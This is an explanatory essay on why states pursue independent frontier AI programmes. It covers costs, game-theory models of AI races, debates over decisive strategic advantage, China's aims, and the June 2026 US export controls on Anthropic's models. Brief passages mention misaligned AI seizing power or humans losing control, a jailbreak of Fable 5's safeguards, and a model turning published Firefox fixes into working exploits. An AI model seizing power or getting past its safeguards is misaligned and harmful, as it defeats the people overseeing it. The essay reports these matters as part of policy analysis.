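# Why states build their own frontier AI programmes, and what could make them stop racing

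## What an independent AI programme is, and who is racing

An independent AI programme is a state's effort to build frontier AI without needing a foreign developer's permission. The state may run the programme itself or leave the work to firms under its own law, as the United States and China mostly do. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it in 2026, so a state that wants to stay there has to keep building new models.

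Two further terms describe where governments and companies think the technology is heading. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, though the exact wording is not settled. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, each use their own definition, but most include performance at or above the human level on tasks that matter, across a general range of work, with some autonomy. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Much of the strategic worry about AGI and ASI is that one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

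"Race" is a loose word too. Several contributors to the same collection mean a competition for an AGI-enabled weapon that they don't define, and its editors cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone. In the narrower sense that matters most for policy, states race when each develops AI faster, or with less care, than it would choose to without a rival.

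### Degrees of independence

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" to mean national control over some or all of the chips, data centres, models and data they depend on. This is often much less than a frontier programme. A fair way to test a claim to sovereign AI is to ask what a foreign supplier could still take away.

A ministry that pays for access to an American model over the internet owns nothing, and the supplier, or the supplier's government, can end that access.

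A state has more control once it has a trained model on its own machines. Training produces a file of numerical parameters, called weights, and some developers publish theirs so that anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of these open-weight models. But the copy doesn't improve, so its user falls behind as the frontier moves and depends on the developer to publish the next model.

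Running a model at scale takes data centres. The United Nations University (UNU) counts more than 5,400 of them in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country. A state's courts and police can reach the machines in a data centre on its own soil, although a foreign firm may still own the building and operate the machines.

A programme is fully independent when it can train the next model. This ability requires researchers, data and a large stock of chips for experiments, and a state cannot acquire it by downloading an existing model.

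All of this depends on chips, and no state is self-sufficient in them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, though its US expansion began operating in 2025. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to a break in the semiconductor supply chain. He also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. So China can train its own models while still needing hardware from abroad, and a smaller country may have impressive new data centres without being able to train anything near the frontier.

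### The field in December 2026

American companies lead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that five labs made up the frontier in computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. No government owns any of them, but during 2026 Washington had a growing say in what they may release and to whom. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is the strongest public model by Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, with 174 against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that week in *The Epoch Brief*.

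How far Chinese firms trail American ones depends on how the gap is measured. When the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). UNU describes the capability gap between the United States and China as essentially closed.

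The best open-weight models are still months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an Artificial Analysis score designed for comparisons over several years. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had done as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no better open model had come out by 3 December.

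Raschka's figure compares open models with closed ones, so it is only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Labs may also have reached these scores earlier with models they haven't released, so the gap between the best systems in each country could be longer or shorter than the public record suggests, and people outside the labs can't estimate it much more precisely than "some months". Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months over the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking skills, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

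Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, argues that a bigger American lead gives the United States less incentive to race and more time to pause at a dangerous moment. A lead also shrinks if the rival can steal the model weights. On that reasoning, a lead of three to seven months is long enough to be worth defending, but any pause for safety work would use up a good part of it.

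Countries other than the United States and China are far behind. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. New capacity doubles every nine months, so if a country adds the same number of chips each quarter, its share of new capacity halves in that time.

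### What a frontier programme costs

People usually quote the cost of the final training run, the long computation that produces a released model. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. These estimates have wide margins of error. They spread the price of the hardware over its working life and add the cost of energy. For the longer trend, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across 45 leading models.

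A finance ministry that budgeted only for the final training run would badly underestimate the cost of a frontier AI programme. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million, each over a twelve-month period ending in 2025.

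Those two budgets make following the frontier look far cheaper than leading it. A follower can read the leaders' papers, pick up rumours about what worked, or train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. If followers do save on experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. That is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, a state that hopes to follow the Chinese example should be aware that it may have been cheap partly because those companies could learn from other companies' frontier models.

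Leading the race has meanwhile become much more expensive. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That covers serving customers as well as research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In a filing to the American securities regulator, Anthropic put its spending over the coming years at more than $895 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). The same filing shows quarterly revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion.

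A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Customers can cover part of that if there are enough of them, but China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A few hundred million dollars a year has been enough to follow behind the leading developers, but competing at the frontier now costs tens of billions a year. A state without large AI firms would have to raise most of that from taxes or a sovereign fund.

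### Payoffs, best replies and two kinds of dilemma

States pay such sums partly because of what they expect others to do, and game theory is the standard tool for reasoning about that. A game is any situation in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything from wealth and standing to the risk of disaster.

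Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once whether to race or hold back, without first seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best reply is the choice that brings it the most, given what the other does. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back as well and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is A's best reply in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, it is B's too. So both race and get 2. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing course alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, since both states would prefer the 3 that mutual restraint would bring, but restraint doesn't last because each can gain a point by abandoning it.

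Swapping the 3s and the 4s makes mutual restraint worth 4 to each state and racing alone worth only 3. Leaders would see things this way if, for example, they thought that even the winner of a hurried race might lose control of its AI. A still does best to race if the other state races, but it now does best to hold back if the other state holds back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, and both states prefer restraint. This is a trust dilemma, in which a state has reason to race only if it fears that the other will.

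How much A must trust B before holding back makes sense depends on the size of the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back brings A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better for A if *p* is above one half. If being left behind is much worse, say −5 instead of 1, A has to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing brings A exactly one point more whatever B does, so no degree of confidence in B is enough.

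The two games therefore call for different remedies. In a trust dilemma, inspections that show B holding back could be enough to end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it saw B holding back, so someone has to change the payoffs, perhaps with a penalty for racing or a claim on part of the winner's gains. Which game two real states are playing depends on how much their leaders value winning and how much they fear a catastrophe, and the formal race models of 2025 and 2026 quantify both.

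### The security dilemma

Two states can grow more afraid of each other even when neither means any harm. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. A government that feels exposed buys arms. Its neighbour cannot be sure why, so it buys arms too, and the first government ends up no safer than before. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

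With AI, the two are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that the military and civilian uses of AI are deeply entangled and often work in the same way, so an inspector would need to look into a state's military and economic secrets to separate them. Hacking is a good example. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model reverse-engineered them into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes would have reached users. (The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.) A government might want a model with that skill only to find the holes in its own networks, but its neighbours would see that it could now break into theirs. In this case the attacker also had a head start on the defender, which was Jervis's other fear.

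Anyone who hopes to slow such a race needs to know why states build their own frontier AI when they could buy access to someone else's, and whether shares or votes in another country's project would make them less inclined to do so. They also need to know under what conditions rivals would stop together, or one of them would withdraw alone.

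## Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead

The security motive for an independent AI programme is the fear that whoever wins the race would gain a decisive strategic advantage that nobody could later undo. A government could tolerate second place if it lost only some trade and prestige. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the strong version of the decisive-advantage argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that he describes as work in progress. He thinks that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it.

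### From a research lead to world government

The argument starts with AI that can do the work of AI researchers. Each model helps to build a better one, so progress speeds up. People in the field call this an intelligence explosion, and in MacAskill's scenario it quickly takes a project from AGI to superintelligence. This assumes that the work isn't held back by other limits, such as a shortage of chips or the time that large experiments take. Companies are trying to automate AI research. Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for AI that builds its own successor in 2028, and MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, according to Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. But code is only part of research, and a lab whose AI writes most of its code may still have to wait for chips.

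For a lead to become decisive, the gap in capability has to widen, and that requires progress to accelerate. Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale and two states follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable. A lead that stays short in time can therefore become very large in capability, provided the follower can't shorten it by theft or imitation. MacAskill adds that the leader is stronger the longer the rapid progress lasts and the less it depends on anyone outside the project.

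The leader must then turn capability into economic and military power. MacAskill imagines a project that automates more than 99% of the economy and builds up an army very rapidly. This assumes that factories and weapons can be built almost as fast as the AI designs them.

The leader might use such power to disarm every other military without bloodshed, stop other countries from developing superintelligence, and take control of resources in space. It alone would decide whether to hand power back. This last step assumes that the AI obeys its owners and that nobody stops them in time. MacAskill describes several checks. If a private company were ahead, its own government could take it over. If a government were ahead, other states could threaten war, or withhold parts that chipmakers need, until it gave them access to the model weights. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain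 would be harder to stop.

The argument requires all four steps to happen. If each had an even chance once the one before it had happened, the probability of all four would be one in sixteen. That is still high enough to frighten a defence ministry if the result is permanent subjection, and MacAskill claims only that nobody can rule out a very fast, long and concentrated explosion. To weaken the motive for racing, a critic has to show that the probability is much lower or that racing is a bad response to the risk.

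### Would the winner dominate?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing when it makes decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the AI race has a finishing line. The case for racing seems to assume that at some level of AI capability the leader can dominate any rival below it, even one just a level behind. They find it more plausible that domination takes a wider gap, such as level 30 against level 15 if successive levels are numbered from 1. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build.

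A lead in AI is hard to keep when rivals can steal the technology. On a common five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months' work won't get them to four or five. A rival that was about to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might happen too fast for rivals to respond in these ways, but it would also make the developers more likely to lose control of their AI, and then no state would hold the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of these points conclusive. The point about theft seems the strongest to followers and leaders alike, because it doesn't depend on what superintelligence can do.

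Racing also creates risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm: misaligned AI seizes power; someone uses an obedient AI to seize power; a frightened state starts a preventive war; a series of smaller shocks brings society down; or competition pushes people to hand over control bit by bit. Technical work on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) removes only the first. The others need laws, treaties and time, and a race leaves less time. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

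They put the argument into payoffs, which they mean as rankings more than measurements. A state's results under three successive views are:

| What happens | The case for racing | After adding the risks | After doubting domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns are prisoner's dilemmas. In the last column, a state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never leaves it worse off, so a state with even slight doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. These payoffs therefore don't fully support Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in that column.

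Their case therefore depends on the claim that a state's own choice changes its rival's, which the table leaves out. If racing is certain to make the rival race too, it brings a payoff of 1. Holding back brings an expected payoff of three times the probability that the rival also holds back. Restraint is therefore better when that probability is above one third. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is sure to race regardless.

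### Nuclear weapons and the years before AGI

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the last step of the chain in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To dominate a nuclear-armed state, he argues, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them all at once, without realistic rehearsal, while the defender could keep adding decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon expects AGI to change little of this, and he worries more about terrorists using it to make biological weapons.

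Fearon's argument is far less reassuring for a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. He accepts that AI could make armies better at taking territory from such a country, so the fear of a decisive lead ought to be greater there than in China or the United States.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning, but no evidence could count against it, and it does little to help a government choose a policy. Fearon at least names the tasks an attacker would have to complete. His case is strongest for the next few years, when a leader would be months ahead and its rivals would have capable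 AI of their own. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, points out that a state might attack a rival's data centres because it expects to lose the race, even if AGI would never have given the winner the advantage it feared. Rendall and his co-authors see reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and it might fight China anyway over Taiwan, where TSMC is based. If a state believes superintelligence is worth racing for, it also has a reason to attack a rival's project. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon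 Futerman, raises the same problem.

The volume's contributors disagree most sharply about how fast to move towards AGI. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the period before AGI, when no government knows how far its rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from crisis to crisis, and she would rather get through it quickly. She thinks AGI might then help to keep the peace by showing leaders how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners and because automated weapons could escalate a clash before any human understood it, which he calls a flash war.

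Brundage has better evidence than Kreps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written policy that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Companies that once held models back for months were giving outside testers days or weeks, though Brundage grants that some of this change came from more practised testing. Kreps's proposal works only if rivals can see one another's progress, but a government that expects the winner to dominate has a strong reason to hide its own. She also concedes that any state opening up alone may lose out. She expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage expected AI to transform cybersecurity by the end of 2025 and was only a few months out. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Li (2026), writing from a state-linked institute in Beijing, describes the disclosure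 in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* and thinks the breakthrough might intensify competition between states.

*The Triple Risk* is the most recent scholarly statement of the case against racing, but two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent. The three risks are that a state loses the race it started, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that one reason to race is that a lead gives a state time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might not wait quietly while America pulled ahead. A lead also helps safety only if the government that holds it is willing to use the time for safety work, and they argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

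### What Washington says and does

American officials have talked about an AI race under both parties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios account of private briefings with President Biden's senior staff, who weighed every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead in AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI plan, and Trump himself declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

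American talk of an AI race may reflect ordinary commercial rivalry more than belief in a decisive lead. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the Trump administration as more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor and keener to keep American technology dominant in world markets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, and in the United States private companies still pay for most of the work. Washington has also loosened its export controls several times and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to allow those sales if it truly expected the first country to build AGI to dominate the world.

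The fear has shaped American rhetoric more consistently than American policy, though officials also use it as a reason to regulate companies less. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but warns against basing a whole strategy on the idea that it has a single endpoint and that whoever gets there first will keep the advantage permanently.

### Two readings of China

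The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. It begins with a 2017 national plan that made AI with strong powers of generalisation a research goal. In 2020, Beijing's city government and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025, the same month that Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, to "win the advantage" in AI. In August, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through industry, science and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. On this reading, frontier research and wide use support each other, so China doesn't have to choose between them. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,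 also describes AGI as a goal of China's national government.

Much of this depends on translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest aim. The Jamestown Foundation interprets some 2025 passages from national bodies as referring to AGI, although they concern large general models and AI agents. Local programmes in Beijing and Shanghai use the term itself, but a city's decision to fund an institute doesn't show that the country has joined a race.

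The better evidence came in March 2026, when China's 15th Five-Year Plan called on the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI. Qian points out that the plan lists general-purpose large models separately, so the term probably does mean AGI here. She also notes that Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as a machine that can act in the physical world, briefed Xi and the Politburo in April 2025. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and the government's targets for 2026 are mostly about putting AI to use. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "pilled" is slang for fully converted.

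That is close to the second reading, in which China mainly wants AI to raise productivity and make up for a shrinking workforce. As far as outsiders can tell, China's spending is consistent with this reading. A sceptic in a debate staged by ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* says an earlier state "megaproject" for AI cost only $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects. Bank of China has since announced a far larger investment of 1 trillion yuan, but it is unclear how much of that would pay for training frontier models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues more broadly that China is competing in several contests while Americans fixate on AGI.

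Many Chinese scientists also expect general intelligence to come from robots that learn by acting in the world, Qian reports. This route would take longer than a software-driven intelligence explosion and would suit a country with many factories and too few chips. American analysts who look for Silicon Valley's terms can miss what Chinese labs are doing. In September 2025, for example, a state-backed institute in Shanghai described a system that had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed its agents' experience back into training, but the institute never called this a step towards self-improving AI. The release of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 in 2026 was another shock to people who had taken Beijing's interest in practical uses to mean that Chinese labs weren't aiming for the frontier, according to The Wire China. By August, ByteDance was reportedly building a rival to Mythos,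 according to Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026).

Xi's calls for cooperation don't settle whether China is racing, because a country that is behind has good reason to make them either way. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country", and at the White House in September he said that China and the United States had more reasons to cooperate than to compete, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contrasts China's support for responsible AI abroad with its flexible oversight at home, and finds that Beijing resists any international framework that might cap its progress.

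On the public record, China's government wants strong domestic models and wants them used everywhere. Nothing published shows it organising the country to reach AGI first. A secret programme might not appear in planning documents, but it would need a great many chips, and China has few to spare. China's aims matter less to American military planners than to scholars, because a country close behind the leader with a good model is a threat whatever its motives. But they matter a great deal in negotiations, since a state that wants growth may accept limits that a state bent on domination would refuse.

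### Can talk of a race start one?

If China isn't racing, American talk of winning an AI race might persuade it to start, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. A state that hears its rival promise to win may conclude that the rival means to dominate it and that mutual restraint is hopeless. In a trust dilemma, losing confidence in the other side's restraint can be enough to start the race.

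Some critics go further and say that interested parties invented the race. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". AI companies have an interest in that story, and OpenAI, for example, has argued that copyright rules would damage America's chances against China. Western observers also have a record of overestimating Chinese progress. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts that American technology shares plunged amid talk of a "Sputnik moment" when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but that later analysis suggested R1's performance was predictable from existing trends.

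But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores in October 2026 are harder to attribute to lobbying. The timing also doesn't support the claim that American rhetoric is the main cause of China's interest in AGI. The Beijing institute opened in 2020, and the Politburo first stressed the development of AGI in spring 2023, after ChatGPT appeared and more than a year before the proposal for a new Manhattan Project. Chinese leaders seem to have reacted to the technology at least as much as to American rhetoric. The critics describe a plausible mechanism, but they haven't shown that this rhetoric led to any particular Chinese decision.

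The Next Web reported that after Moonshot released a model in July 2026 that was said to rival the best American ones, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, floated sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in response. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, write that American restrictions on advanced technology have spurred China to develop its own. Those restrictions would give Beijing a reason to build at home even without any American talk of a race.

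## Fear of dependence on foreign suppliers, and other reasons to build at home

In June 2026 America's allies learned that Washington could restrict their access to AI, as well as China's. A state can fear that a foreign supplier, or that supplier's government, might one day cut it off, even if it doesn't believe that AI will let anyone dominate the world.

### How dependence becomes leverage

A developer can refuse any request a customer sends to its model over the internet. The host state (the state whose law and force govern the place where a leading AI project operates) can order the developer to refuse, and the order can take effect within hours.

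A host state can also delay foreigners' access without refusing it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which American developers may show advanced models to their own government up to 30 days before release, so that officials can check them for hacking ability and other security risks. The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The European Union has already had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos, getting access about two months after the company began sharing it with a small group of American organisations, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A two-month delay matters far more to people who defend a power grid than to an office that drafts reports, because an attacker with a comparable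 model could use the time to find the grid's vulnerabilities before the defenders do.

A supplier could also give foreigners a weaker model, and they might not be able to tell. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came back in July 2026 with new guardrails after its withdrawal, some users complained that it had got worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The complaints are poor evidence that it had, and nothing suggests that Anthropic treated foreigners differently from Americans. But users can't inspect a model that runs on someone else's machines, so they had little way to check.

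The supplier of a foreign model can read what its customers send. A finance ministry that used one to plan for a currency crisis would be sending its plans abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid court order can make American firms hand over data even if it is stored in another country. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) expects suppliers to watch their customers more, because a government that wants to control how people use AI needs the companies to monitor users and judge their intentions.

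Finally, a host state can set conditions on who may use a model and what it wants in return. *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that the United States has asked labs to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities. IPPR also worries that Britain could become unable to regulate AI on its own terms. A government whose hospitals run on American models would hesitate to fine an American AI company, and might struggle to find out whether the company had broken the rules. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, points out that a state with no access to a system's weights and training data needs the vendor's consent to check it for bias, even when the system helps decide who gets welfare payments.

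### The withdrawal of June 2026

At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government that put its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export controls. Anthropic had released them only days before. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. American citizens were still allowed to use them, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

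Officials had to stretch the law to call foreign use of American models an export, because the models' weights never left the United States. Reddie traces the argument to the idea of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it even if both people are in the United States. If using a model counts as seeing the technology, a host state can apply export law to every foreign customer. Lawyers still disagree about whether existing statutes allow this.

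The government's letter gave no detailed reason. A researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials about it. Anthropic looked at a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Every model the company tried the technique on could produce the same result, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The White House disagreed with Anthropic, and a senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts then signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

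Some people instead blame the order on Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Others see the order as a continuation of the company's dispute with the administration, which began when Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon used its models. If the jailbreak was the cause, foreign governments would be safer buying from a supplier with better safeguards, but if politics was the cause, they can do little to protect themselves except keep an alternative ready.

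The government restored access in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In return Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including actively looking for and dealing with security problems, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by the German broadcaster DW.

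So Americans lost access too, and AI Frontiers suggests that Washington may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. That makes the episode weak evidence that Washington planned to pressure its allies, but much better evidence that it could. The approved American organisations also regained access to Mythos 5 several days before any foreign government did.

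At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it launched the model broadly in July after the administration approved. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, describes these events and argues that a framework isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that don't cooperate. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it, so allies can't look up the rules to see whether they can count on the next American model. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

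### How allied governments reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said within two days that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In France, the presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. His rival Jordan Bardella called for AI sovereignty, as did Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Kim's *Mythos Export Controls?* (2026), a report for a South Korean broadcaster, describes allies realising that they urgently need their own technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, many politicians avoided blaming America by name, but said that frontier AI had become critical infrastructure and that any government able to block it was a risk.

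Aura Salla, a Member of the European Parliament, responded to the shutdown by saying that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. AI Frontiers replied that Europe's defenders need such models to find and repair flaws before attackers use them. But a week into the shutdown, it judged that the economic damage would be modest, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable 5 and remained on sale, open-weight models were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American AI deep into their public services. It expected the US government to restore access, which happened less than two weeks later.

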